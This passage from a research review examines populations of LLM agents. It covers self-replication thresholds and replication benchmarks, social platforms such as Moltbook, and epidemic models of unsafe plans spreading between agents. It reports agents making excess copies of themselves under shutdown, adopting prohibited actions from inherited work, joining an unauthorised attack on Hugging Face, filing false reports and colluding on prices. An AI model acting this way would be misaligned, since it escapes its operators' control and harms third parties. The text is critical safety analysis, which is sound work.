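Here τ is the length of an interval, *dN/dt* is the rate of growth, and *p₀* is the chance of success for a group of known size *N₀*. The number β measures how much the agents gain from collaborating. Setting additions equal to losses gives the critical size:

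*N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)*

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but would need to succeed 20% of the time to replace their losses. Each agent therefore leaves only half a successor on average, and the population shrinks. With β = 0.035, doubling the number of agents lowers the chance of failure by only 2.4%, yet any population above about 463 agents grows, even though the individual agents are no more capable. Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect.

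The result depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What could happen if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| The mix of models, tools and budgets stays the same | Weaker new agents could lower the chance of success |
| A success adds agents in proportion to the population's size | Additions could fall behind losses in large populations |
| Computing power and other resources don't run out | Growth would level off |
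| The share of agents lost is the same at every size | Large populations might be easier to detect and shut down |
| A success adds more agents than the population loses in an interval | The population would shrink even if every attempt succeeded |
| Each additional level of search solves the same fraction of the remaining failures, at exponentially rising cost | The chance of success might never reach the necessary level |
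| Useful work grows in proportion to the number of agents | Coordination problems could raise or remove the threshold |

Crawley and Tanaka examined alternatives to the last assumption. If useful work grows more slowly than the population, the threshold in one example rises to about 1,714. With a communication bottleneck, the threshold is about 550, and no population can grow if β is too low. If agents increasingly interfere with each other, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow.

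The main example assumes that a success adds agents in proportion to the population's size. Increasing the population from 16 to 463 therefore multiplies the number of agents added by each success by 29, although it only doubles the chance of success. If a success added a fixed number of agents instead, losses would grow 29-fold while additions only doubled, so the larger population would do worse.

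There is little data to test the model. Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a software security benchmark and a web search benchmark. Neither benchmark measures whether agents can add other agents, and many different curves could fit three data points. On the security benchmark, the fitted values of β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the language model did. Putting these values into the example moves the threshold from about 1,780 agents to about 88.

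The model shows why a safe result with 16 agents may not hold for many more, though it doesn't show that any current population is near a threshold. This is a practical concern because OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem. Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing population size gradually, in controlled environments, and measuring at each stage how the chance of success changes. Developers would need to repeat this for every new generation of models.

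### Replication tests on real infrastructure

Other researchers have tested agents on copying working systems. Most early tests measured whether agents could do this. RepliBench, for example, divides replication into obtaining resources, copying a model's weights, running the copy and keeping it running. Another study found that 11 of 32 AI systems could complete the whole process.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) also measured whether agents make more copies than a task needs. They tested 21 models in an isolated cluster of computers that resembled a company's production system, with ten trials per model in each of two scenarios. In one, the agent had to keep a service responsive under heavy load. In the other, it had to keep the service available while an automated process shut down copies of it. The prompts did not mention replication. For four of the models,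 the table shows the share of trials in which the model made at least one copy and the share in which it made too many.

| Model | Heavy load: copied | Heavy load: too many copies | Shutdowns: copied | Shutdowns: too many copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

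Qwen2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were equally able to make copies under heavy load, but only Qwen2.5 made too many. The results were reversed in the shutdown scenario, so a single scenario can't show whether a model is generally restrained.

These results are weak evidence of agents escaping control. Under heavy load, running more copies was the intended solution, and the agents had permission to use the cluster's management tools. Commercial models such as Claude ran outside the cluster, so the agents copied the program that calls the model but not the model's weights. In the shutdown scenario, making spare copies is a reasonable response to an instruction to keep a service available.

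Some of the paper's conclusions also conflict with its own figures. It states that the Claude models stopped replicating when told not to use the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial. The paper also concludes that reasoning made Qwen3-32B less risky in the shutdown scenario, lowering its risk score from 0.85 to 0.70. According to the same table, however, the model made too many copies in 70% of trials with reasoning and 40% without. The paper's formula also can't give a score of 0.85 for the version without reasoning.

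Finally, the researchers threatened to shut the agent down if it failed. The share of trials in which o4-mini made copies despite the ban on using resources rose from 20% to 30%. The researchers see this as a sign that pressure to survive weakens restraint, but the difference is one trial in ten.

### Measuring a population that changes during the run

A changing number of agents complicates even simple averages. *TerraLingua* reports artifacts per agent, but a rate per step alive would be fairer, as it would for the crimes in Emergence World. If theft increases late in a run as the population grows, the agents may have become more aggressive, or there may be more of them competing for the same food. Runs with a fixed population of the same size could help separate these explanations.

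Shared ancestry makes the final agents more alike. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), each new agent inherits an altered copy of an existing agent's prompt. In one type of market, the agents evolved towards shorter output, and on average 93% of the final population descended from the most successful founder. In another type, agents became more accurate, and the average was 47%. Even in a neutral control, it was 32%.

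The control is essential because one family can come to dominate by luck. Without it, a researcher might credit the whole 47% to selection for accuracy. Similarly, if the last agents in a run have inherited unusually cooperative personalities, cooperation may have helped their ancestors survive, or the population may happen to descend from a cooperative founder. Descendants also inherit any faulty instruction in an ancestor's prompt. Shared ancestry is another reason to treat each run as one independent observation.

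Survivorship bias can distort data on when agents reproduce, because the data leave out agents that were still accumulating resources when the run ended. An exponentially growing population also contains many young agents, so a 200-step run will tend to miss late reproduction. This may partly explain why most agents in Masumori and Ikegami's experiment were found to reproduce soon after reaching 150 units.

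Entire runs can also disappear from the data. If two of five populations die out by step 500, an average at step 1,000 covers only the three that survived. Researchers should report how many runs each average includes and give the number of extinctions as a separate result.

### How caps alter the results

Limits on population size can change the behaviour researchers want to study. In their later runs, Masumori and Ikegami capped the population at 60 and stated the cap in the prompt. GPT-4.1-mini agents largely stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. A cap also makes attacks more rewarding, because killing an agent provides energy and also makes room for offspring. Attack rates under a cap may therefore not apply to populations that can grow freely. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with caps of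 120 and 240, and by comparing agents that know about the cap with agents that don't. They should also record reproduction attempts blocked by the cap, which show how much the agents would have reproduced without it.

If researchers with a limited budget stop each run after a fixed number of model calls, they will observe growing populations for fewer generations than shrinking ones. When a population grows by 10% per generation for 50 generations and every agent makes the same number of calls, about half of all the calls fall in the last seven generations. Comparing all runs at the same generation avoids this problem, but the comparison can only extend to the generation at which the first run reached the limit.

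Agents' lifespan can determine whether a population grows or shrinks. An agent that creates one successor per 100 steps leaves an average of 1.1 successors if it lives for 110 steps and 0.9 if it lives for 90. A study that tests only one lifespan may therefore report growth where a slightly shorter lifespan would have led to extinction, or extinction where a slightly longer one would have led to growth.

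Caps on the number of agents are also a safety measure, but their effect is hard to predict if collaboration creates a critical population size. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a cap of 100 agents would be far below the critical size at the lowest value of β from the security benchmark, but above it at the highest.

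## Open platforms where agents and people mix

In the experiments described so far, researchers created the population and knew every agent's instructions. Observational studies instead record agents that other people are already using. They can cover far more agents than most closed experiments, and the agents act for real owners who may have money or a reputation at stake. But researchers can't control who joins, what instructions the agents have or how much their owners steer them. They also can't rerun the platform. Its agents share one history, so even 180,000 of them provide only one observation of how such a platform develops.

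### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, resembles the discussion site Reddit but is meant for AI agents to use and people to watch. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts. Many run on OpenClaw, a program that prompts an agent at regular intervals to check the site and decide whether to post. Within days, people were sharing screenshots in which agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete.

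*Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes a Moltbook database that anyone could read and change. The database exposed 35,000 email addresses, private messages and the keys to 1.5 million agents. About 17,000 people owned those agents, an average of 88 each. People could also post as agents or edit existing posts, so a post from the first days may not be what its listed author wrote. Moltbook closed these gaps within hours of the first report.

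Much of the site's content is not discussion. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) contains 2.6 million posts from the first 78 days. Two communities for creating cryptocurrency tokens accounted for 19% of them, and 14% came from accounts that had used the same title more than once. A keyword search flagged 64% as related to cryptocurrency, although the researchers warn that such labels are approximate.

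Some overall patterns resemble those of human forums. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that a few accounts produce a large share of the activity and that attention to a post fades with time. The unequal activity is weak evidence of social behaviour, because it would also appear if owners set their agents to post at very different rates and no agent read another's posts.

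*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compared Moltbook's first six months with six months of Reddit in 2008, when Reddit's users had just gained the ability to create communities. Moltbook's communities were more alike than Reddit's, their content drifted away from the topics in their names, and agents returned each other's comments less often.

The size of this last difference is uncertain. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that only 1.09% of links between commenters were mutual, compared with 20% to 30% in human social networks. But Li's data contain just 11.6% of the comments from the period, and a mutual link is visible only if the data include comments in both directions. If comments were missing at random and each link consisted of one comment, the true rate would be about 9%.

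### Who wrote a post?

People can influence a post in several ways, and only some of them affect its timing.

| How the post comes about | What a person decides | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wakes on schedule and chooses to post | The agent's personality, interests and schedule | Regular if it posts at nearly every check |
| The owner tells the agent to post about something | The topic and the moment | Often irregular |
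| A person posts directly under the agent's name | Every word | Any pattern |
| A script sends prepared text | The text and the schedule | Often very regular |

*Behind the Prompt* (2026) argues that no observer can reliably tell from a single post whether an agent acted on its own, because its owner could always have given private instructions that produce the same post at the same time. However, an agent that reacts to a public event faster than a person could write instructions probably acted on its own. Groups of accounts can still differ in measurable ways.

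Li tried to distinguish autonomous accounts from those influenced by people by how regularly they posted. Li used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give 1.3. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as influenced by people, and the rest fell in between. The other 82% of accounts had too few posts to classify.

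The test is likely to miss many agents that nobody is prompting. An agent may check the site every four hours but find something to post only some of the time. If it posts at each check with probability *p*, the coefficient is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half of its checks scores 0.71, too high to count as autonomous, and only agents that post at more than three quarters of their checks score below 0.5. *Autoreflection* (2026) adds other reasons an unprompted agent may post irregularly, such as a laptop that shuts down or an owner who runs out of credit.

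Regular timing doesn't prove that an agent chose what to post, because scripts are regular too. The accounts Li classified as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, or about once every two hours, although Moltbook's instructions were to wait at least four hours between checks. Many of these accounts therefore weren't following the schedule the test is based on.

Li's main validation comes from an outage after the security failure. In the first six hours after the site restarted, irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those posting, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to confirm that people were operating the irregular accounts, but also writes that the regular agents came back first. The restart had cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect both groups. Li also gives the length of the outage as 44 hours, but the stated start and end are almost 68 hours apart.

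The outage itself can create the irregularity. An agent with six gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours scores 1.4, which would count as human influence unless the calculation leaves out the long gap. Only accounts that posted both before and after the outage would have a gap from it.

Checking the rhythm test requires accounts whose operation is known. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) put its own agents on Moltbook with a fixed routine, and each completed about 400 sessions in a week. Timing data from such agents, and from others that people prompt by hand, would show how often the test is wrong.

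### Which early claims survived

Six themes had attracted attention, and Li traced each to the first account that posted about it. The first accounts to post about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency had irregular timing, and the first to post anti-human content fell in the middle group. Li couldn't classify the other two. Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account, but only 15.3% of all classified accounts were clearly autonomous, so four picked at random would include none about 51% of the time.

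Li also found that all six themes became rarer after the restart. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of all posts, which Li attributes to people no longer promoting them. The phrase "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 4.4%, but Li explains that drop differently because the phrase came from the instruction file that Moltbook gave to agents. A decline alone therefore can't show that people were promoting a theme.

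No one has proven that Moltbook's agents developed a culture by themselves, and staging by people has been shown only in particular cases. Li cites an investigation by Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several widely shared screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

The discussions of consciousness on Moltbook may not have been emergent, even if agents wrote all of them. A pattern is emergent only if no central instruction produced it, and the platform's instruction file suggested that agents "start a discussion about AI/agent life".

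More modest findings have held up better. Exchanges on the site were mostly shallow. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment. This fits the finding in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that agents largely ignored feedback.

### Chirper.ai, where the operator ran the agents

Chirper.ai, launched in April 2023, resembles the social network X. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) explains that a person writes a character description, and the platform's software determines what the account posts and whom it follows. This makes authorship much clearer than on Moltbook, because owners don't prompt individual posts, though they still influence posts through the description.

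*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million English posts and more than a million interactions among 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow similar agents as expected by chance. Over a year, the similarity between connected agents increased about sixfold, while their posts moved away from their original descriptions. The increase also appeared among 4,805 agents with no description, so shared descriptions can't explain it.

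Hashemi and Macy say this is consistent with social influence but acknowledge that their study can't establish causes. An alternative explanation is that the underlying models changed. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Chirper.ai used a pool of models during almost the same period. If the operator replaced some of them, agents might have become more alike without influencing each other. Researchers should therefore compare, month by month, the similarity between connected agents with the similarity between agents that never connected.

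Moltbook and Chirper.ai also differ in how often links are mutual. On Chirper.ai, 42.8% of follows were mutual, about the same as in human networks. This figure isn't directly comparable to Moltbook's 1.09%, which is based on comments, because following an account is a lasting choice that takes almost no effort, whereas a comment responds to one post. Still, the Chirper.ai figure shows that LLM agents don't always form one-way networks.

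### A village with 239 agents

From 30 May to 27 June 2026, people attending Edge Esmeralda, a temporary community in Healdsburg, California, could have a personal agent that acted for them. The organisers' report, Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, counts 239 of these agents, which answered questions about the calendar, booked events and negotiated with each other about who their owners should meet.

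The matching system identified 9,688 possible connections and suggested 572 of them to residents. In 147 cases both people accepted and began chatting. For these accepted connections, negotiations between agents took a median of 4.9 seconds, while the two people took a median of 20 hours to agree.

These figures measure how people used the system, not how much it changed their social lives. Some of the 147 pairs might have met anyway, since residents shared meals and talks. Residents who set up an agent may also have been keener than others to meet people. The event lasted four weeks, so the organisers could have given a random half of the interested residents their agents two weeks after the rest and compared the two groups in the meantime.

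Residents created 82 AI personas that helped allocate a real fund by judging 35 proposals. A program combined their judgements into ten awards of $1,000, and residents didn't confirm the final allocation. One owner said their persona had voted "pretty much how I would have", while another had to correct a vote. Agents also invented personal details about their owners and together used up shared credits.

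Before the event, Edge Esmeralda (2026) promised hypotheses registered in advance, surveys at the start and end, and an anonymised dataset. The organisers' report on the month contains counts and anecdotes but no survey results, and describes the month as an "initial field test". The organisers now want to compare decisions made by people, decisions made by agents with human approval, and a mixture of the two.

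### What an account does and doesn't identify

On an open platform, one person may run several accounts, and an account may not correspond to a single agent. On Moltbook, four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in Li's first period, nearly all on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests a single operator. If so, a study of that week's comments would partly measure one person's scripts. Researchers should group accounts that share an owner or act in close coordination, count each group once, and check whether the results change without the most active groups.

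The opposite problem appeared in California. According to Huxiu's Chinese article *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), two personas took part in the same forum discussion on 13 June, and the records showed that both posts came from one account. Counting participants by name would therefore count that account twice.

Researchers usually don't know the model, prompt or memory of an agent on Moltbook. If Moltbook's communities differ from Reddit's, the cause could be language models in general, one popular model or the instructions that owners wrote. Writing style offers some help, since a program in *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) that picked a text's author from 50 accounts was right 89.6% of the time on Moltbook and 45.8% on Reddit. A sudden change in an account's style could therefore be a sign of a new model, prompt or operator, but it wouldn't show which one had changed.

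Missing posts create a further bias. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that its data exclude deleted, private and heavily moderated content, so they overrepresent the content that remained. The crawl for *Form Without Function* (2026) shows part of the problem because it recorded whether the platform had marked a post as deleted or as spam. It found that 10% of posts were labelled as spam. Comments are harder to collect. Gautam and colleagues had 1.2 million by mid-April, but *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) gives the platform's own total as 14.3 million two weeks earlier.

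Finally, the platform changes during the study. The share of accounts Li classified as autonomous was 9.2% just before the outage, 47.9% just after it, 39.3% a few days later and 15.3% over the full fourteen days. Part of this variation comes from the method, because an account can look regular over a short period but not over a longer one. Gautam and colleagues saw no sudden change in the number of posts when Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March, but the agents writing them could have changed. Researchers should report results separately for the periods before and after such events, and repeat the analysis on accounts active in both.

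### What researchers owe the people behind the accounts

Some early studies treated Moltbook as if no people were involved. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) states that its dataset contains no human-generated content and poses minimal privacy risk. Wiz found that people could post as agents, which undermines the first claim. The privacy claim is also doubtful, because an agent that describes helping its owner may reveal the owner's job, health or plans. *MoltNet* (2026) notes that many agents were linked to their owners' X accounts, and it deliberately does not analyse or report that information.

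Gautam and colleagues recognise that owners may not have expected anyone to archive their agents' posts. They withheld the list of which agents follow each other because it might reveal which ones share an owner, but the published files include a column for the owner's X username, which identifies people more directly.

Collecting data is easier to justify when it is public, but researchers still don't have permission to publish everything they find. They should remove usernames, contact details and passwords before sharing data, and avoid long quotations that someone could trace to an owner with a search engine. *MoltGraph* (2026) advises users of its data not to identify individuals, to report aggregate results and to follow ethics guidance when combining the data with other sources. Researchers should handle leaked material more strictly. They can cite Wiz's ratio of agents to owners without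 downloading the exposed records, and Wiz deleted its own copy.

Keeping deleted posts in a dataset reduces the bias towards surviving content, but their owners may have deleted them because the posts revealed something personal. One compromise is to keep the date, community and topic of a deleted post and discard the text and account name.

Researchers who have a platform's permission don't necessarily have its users' permission. Hashemi and Macy obtained consent from Chirper.ai's creators and state that they collected no human user data. But people wrote the descriptions that the study analysed, and these can contain personal information.

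The organisers in California could ask people directly. In their onboarding presentation, Edge Esmeralda's *Agent Village Experiment* (2026), they told residents that outside companies' models would process their messages, that agents would ask before sharing information with the village, and that anyone could leave at any time. They also warned residents not to tell their agents secrets. About 4% of residents' requests to their agents still concerned sensitive matters such as grief or identity. With so few participants, removing a name may not hide who made such a request.

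The presentation also said that agents would confirm before acting on a resident's behalf, but the $10,000 allocation didn't meet that standard. Consent from agents' owners also doesn't cover people without agents. The agents could read the attendee directory and summarise the main group chat, which could include people who had never set up an agent. Organisers of similar studies should tell everyone in the community what the agents can read, and let people without an agent opt out too.

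## How failures spread between agents and how rules slow them

When many agents fail at the same time, the cause may lie in a model they share, in what they tell each other or in how their actions combine. In a shared failure, copies of one model make the same mistake independently. In a transmitted failure, an agent passes a bad plan or a false statement to others through messages, files or shared memory. In a group-level failure, actions that would be harmless alone cause harm together, as when five programs each request a reasonable amount of computing power and overload their server.

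| Kind of failure | How to recognise it | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Agents fail just as often when they run alone | Using different models |
| Transmitted | Agents fail less often after researchers cut their link to the others | Fewer links, more resistant recipients, faster correction |
| Group-level | Every action is acceptable alone, but the combination is not | Limits on the total, or different incentives |

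In real incidents, it can be hard to tell whether a failure spread between agents or whether they already shared the same weakness. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on separate cybersecurity tests began using an unauthorised message board, and about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it, which suggests that the behaviour spread between them. But Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have brought together agents that already had this weakness as well as spreading it to new ones.

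Anderson also warns about environments that many agents share, such as a company's codebase. One bad file can affect every agent that reads it, even if the agents never exchange messages. The failure is shared if the file was there from the start and transmitted if an agent wrote it during the run. Researchers therefore need to log who wrote and who read each file.

### The epidemic account

Wu, Ying and colleagues (September 2026) proposed in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* that unsafe plans spread through a population like an infection. Each agent in their model is in one of four states. A susceptible agent has had no contact with an unsafe plan. An exposed agent has received one but has not yet acted on it or passed it on. An infected agent follows the plan and can spread it. A recovered agent has corrected itself, or someone has isolated or reset it.

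These states describe the text an agent is working from, while the model's weights stay the same. Two copies of a model can therefore be in different states, and recovery doesn't make an agent immune.

The first infected agent comes up with an unsafe plan on its own. Wu and colleagues call this "mutation", although in biology the word would suggest that the infection itself had changed. A mutation can be rare in any one decision but still likely to occur in a large population. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an unsafe plan, the chance of at least one in 10,000 independent decisions is 63%.

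### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R₀, is the branching model's *R* applied to infection: the average number of agents that one infected agent infects in a population that is otherwise susceptible. If all agents are alike, it is:

*R₀ = λq/γ*

Here λ is the number of agents that an infected agent's output reaches per hour, q is the probability that a recipient adopts the plan, and γ is the hourly recovery rate, so an agent stays infected for 1/γ hours on average.

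Suppose an agent infected with an unsafe plan contacts two others per hour and stays infected for an hour and a half, so it contacts three in total. If each adopts the plan with probability 0.4, the average number of agents it infects, R₀, is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and the infection can keep growing. If operators detect infected agents sooner and shorten the infection to one hour, R₀ falls to 0.8, and an outbreak infects an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first. Training that makes unsafe plans rarer would reduce the number of outbreaks, but without faster detection R₀ would still be 1.2.

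Modeling how a failure spreads among several kinds of agents requires a table of how many agents of each kind an infected agent infects on average. Suppose planners send work only to executors, and executors report only to planners. An infected planner infects four executors on average, and each infected executor infects 0.2 planners. One infected planner therefore leads to an average of 0.8 infected planners two steps later. R₀ per step is √(4 × 0.2), or about 0.89. Because this is below 1, the infection dies out even though each infected planner infects four executors.

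### What the experiments measured

Wu and colleagues tested whether agents adopt an unsafe plan, using 20 simulated tasks such as handling refunds or medical data. In each task, the agent could inspect the case and then either take a prohibited action or resolve it safely. Some agents received a legitimate task and others a direct malicious request. A third group received the record of another agent's unfinished work on the malicious request, with the instruction "Continue". The record contained the request, the reasoning, the results of the inspections and a prohibited action ready to run. The researchers produced these records with a modified model with weaker safeguards.

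The table shows how often agents carried out the prohibited action:

| Model | Legitimate task | Direct request | Inherited work | p-value, direct against inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 0.004 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% | 0.07 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% | 0.016 |

Inherited work raised the average rate from 40% to 69%. Agents often obeyed the malicious request even without inherited work, so much of the harm comes from the request itself. Each model did each task only once per condition. Two more models, tested with a slightly different format, showed increases of 40 and 28 percentage points. After a Bonferroni correction for all six models, only the DeepSeek result in the table would remain significant.

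The researchers also shortened the records to about a quarter, half or three quarters of their length. DeepSeek never took the prohibited action when given these shortened records. GLM-5.3-flash took it in 6 of 60 cases, all among the 22 in which the record ended with a complete command to a tool. Wu and colleagues suggest that a fully specified action influences the recipient more than a long but unfinished argument. DeepSeek's result is weak evidence of resistance, because it never completed these tasks safely either. It timed out 22 times, which matches the number of records ending in a complete command, so the interrupted command may have stalled it.

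These experiments can't provide a reproduction number because they cover a single handoff, and nobody measured how many agents an infected agent would reach or how long it would stay infected. The researchers also showed that two supposedly independent test environments could exchange data under a common tool's default settings, but they supplied the address themselves and no model took part. The low rates of harmful actions on legitimate tasks are imprecise too. With no harmful actions in 20 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

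Recovery is the least tested part of the account. An agent that doesn't carry out the prohibited action may have recognised the problem or may have got stuck. Resetting an agent may not help if the plan has reached its long-term memory. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, warn that agents that update their own memory and tools can carry a harmful instruction from one session to the next. If several agents share that memory, operators have to clean it as well as reset the agents.

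### How content changes on the way

The epidemic model allows for a plan that arrives incomplete, but it doesn't describe how agents rewrite what they pass on. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this rewriting in a chain of three agents. An engineer, the only agent to see a technical report, explained it to an advertising designer, who wrote an advertisement that a product manager then polished.

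The researchers did three runs with each of five product reports. A language model compared the final advertisements with the reports and rated the distortion from 1 (accurate) to 10 (invented). The average ratings for the five products ranged from 5.7 to 7.3. Of 61 changes, 32 were omissions, 24 were exaggerations, three were misrepresentations and two were inventions. A typical omission would be advertising a product as suitable for the beach when the report said it was waterproof only in a pool.

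The experiment doesn't show how much of the distortion came from the handoffs. Advertisements exaggerate anyway, and the experiment had no comparison with a single agent that read the report and wrote the advertisement itself. Rating the text after each step would have shown where the distortion arose.

An agent that passes on an instruction may omit a condition such as "only with the customer's permission" and keep the rest. An instruction that was safe when first written can then become harmful without any agent intending harm. An omission can also stop an unsafe plan from working by removing a detail it needs.

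### Where the comparison with disease fails

Copies of one model may all respond to a message in the same way, whereas people differ in their resistance to a disease. Suppose an infected agent sends a plan to five others, each with a 40% chance of adopting it. If their responses are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one adopts the plan. If they always respond identically, that chance falls to 40%, but all five adopt the plan when it happens. R₀, the average number of agents that one infected agent infects, is 2 in both cases, so it can't be used on its own to estimate the risk of many agents failing at once.

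Contact also works differently, because a post on a message board can reach thousands of agents at once and remain readable after its author has stopped running. Agents can also look for such posts deliberately, as some of the OpenAI agents may have done. If the agents that seek out a plan are also the ones most willing to follow it, a study of those agents will overestimate how easily the plan would spread to others.

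In simple epidemic models, each contact carries a separate risk of infection. Agents may instead respond to how many others have adopted a behaviour, as they did in Baumann and Starnini's experiments on sharing political posts. A plan might then fail to spread from one agent but spread quickly once several have adopted it. Warnings and corrections can also spread through the same channels as the plan, and most diseases have no close equivalent.

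Finally, the model applies only if something passes from one agent to another. It can't explain an overloaded server if each agent requested too much for its own reasons.

### Competition for shared resources

Huang and colleagues tested five agents that shared a server with 20 units of computing power. Each agent could request between 2 and 8 units. If the total exceeded 20, every agent's share fell steeply. Each agent would have received 4 units if all five had requested 4, but only 2 if all five had requested 8. The researchers told agents to put their own work first, to put the system first, or to pursue both aims without a stated priority. The last two instructions reduced the overload, but none of the three eliminated it.

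This was one of 15 scenarios, most of which had between three and ten runs per condition. The table gives results from six others:

| Scenario | Failure | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Three sellers set prices for ten rounds | Prices rise or stay high | 1 of 5 runs with plain instructions, 0 of 5 with advice to value long-term returns, 3 of 5 with a patient personality as well |
| One explorer tells another what each location is worth | False reports | 72 of 128 reports, with some in all eight runs |
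| Ten agents assess a false news story, seven of them using popular sources | The final verdict is "true" | 6 of 10 runs |
| Five agents choose a medical treatment, and one is a biased senior doctor | The doctor's wrong choice wins | 0 of 10 runs, or 10 of 10 if the prompt emphasises the doctor's experience |
| A team receives an ambiguous travel or trading request | No agent asks what it means | Every run with a team, no run with a single agent |
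| Two agents try to pass a secret number past a censor | The number gets through | 0 of 10 runs |

The price experiment gives only weak evidence of collusion. The paper's formal definition requires sellers to deter each other from undercutting, but the experiment recorded only whether prices rose or stayed high. With five runs per condition, the difference between one case and three could easily be due to chance.

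In the exploration scenario, agents had to put the team's score first and their own second. In the one run the paper presents in detail, the two explorers still chose the two most valuable locations in every round. The false reports helped one agent take the better location but didn't lower the team's total.

Another scenario shows why judging a group-level failure requires a clear standard of success. Three agents shared a processor that was cheap for 20 hours, and each had a two-stage job that needed 10. An agent that had finished a stage could move another to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, the first agent, A, used this option to help C but never B. Huang and colleagues describe this alliance as monopolisation. But the rules allowed at most two agents to finish, and none would have finished if nobody had changed the queue. When A and C helped each other for free, both finished.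 When changing the queue carried a fee, the alliance broke down and only A finished. The fee reduced what the paper counts as monopolisation, but it also reduced the number of completed jobs from two to one.

### Safeguards that did not carry over to the group

Ambiguous requests are the clearest case. GPT-4o asked for clarification when it worked alone, but in teams the agents guessed what the user meant. The agents in teams also had specific roles, such as turning a request into a travel plan, and the instructions for those roles may have stopped them from asking. To show that teamwork was the cause, Huang and colleagues would need to test a single agent with the same role.

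In the medical scenario, the agents that came after the senior doctor followed the wrong recommendation every time, despite a warning that authorities can be wrong. An auditor on the team didn't prevent this, but its instructions limited it to checking for allergies, dosage errors and similar dangers, so it had little room to reject a plausible but inferior treatment.

A decision-making moderator that was given a firm opinion in advance still usually abandoned it when most of its advisers disagreed. It gave up a correct view in all four runs where seven of ten advisers supported the wrong repair for a phone, and a wrong view in three of the four runs where seven supported the right one.

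Warnings about the consequences also had limited effect. In another scenario, agents knew that their project would fail if any step went unclaimed. When two of the three steps offered low rewards, the project still failed in all three runs.

Huang and colleagues conclude that safeguards for individual agents are not enough. Their experiments support this mainly for safeguards written into prompts, since they didn't test additional safety training or outside monitors. They recommend changing the rules of the system as well, for example by auditing agents or rewarding honest reports. One such change, telling a summarising agent to propose compromises, looked promising when three agents with conflicting cultural values had to plan a festival. All three runs reached agreement with this instruction, compared with one of three without it. But the summarising agent also scored the level of agreement,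 so it was judging the success of its own proposals.

### Enforcing rules where agents interact

An operator can monitor its own agent or train a model to behave well, but neither protects the operator from other people's agents. In November 2026, Hyland-Wood and colleagues therefore tested checks at the point where one agent's action affects another. They used their rebuilt version of Emergence World. Each town had ten Grok agents, and each run lasted two or three simulated days.

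In the prevention condition, every action became a signed entry in a shared record, and a program refused any use of the four crime tools before it took effect. In the deterrence conditions, crimes went ahead, but victims and witnesses could report them. A proven report brought an immediate penalty. Proof came either from witnesses, with success rates based on Australian police statistics, or from the signed record. The table covers five runs per condition:

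| Enforcement | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 39 |
| Penalties with proof from witnesses | 267 | 18 |
| Penalties with proof from the record | 260 | 9 |
| Refusal of crime tools | 0 | 0 |

No crimes were possible in these five runs because the program always refused the tool needed to commit one, but agents still made 37 attempts. In an earlier experiment that allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run used up their allowance for intimidation and switched to punching. A check that covers only the most common harmful action may therefore lead agents to switch to another. Signing every action without checking it had no clear effect.

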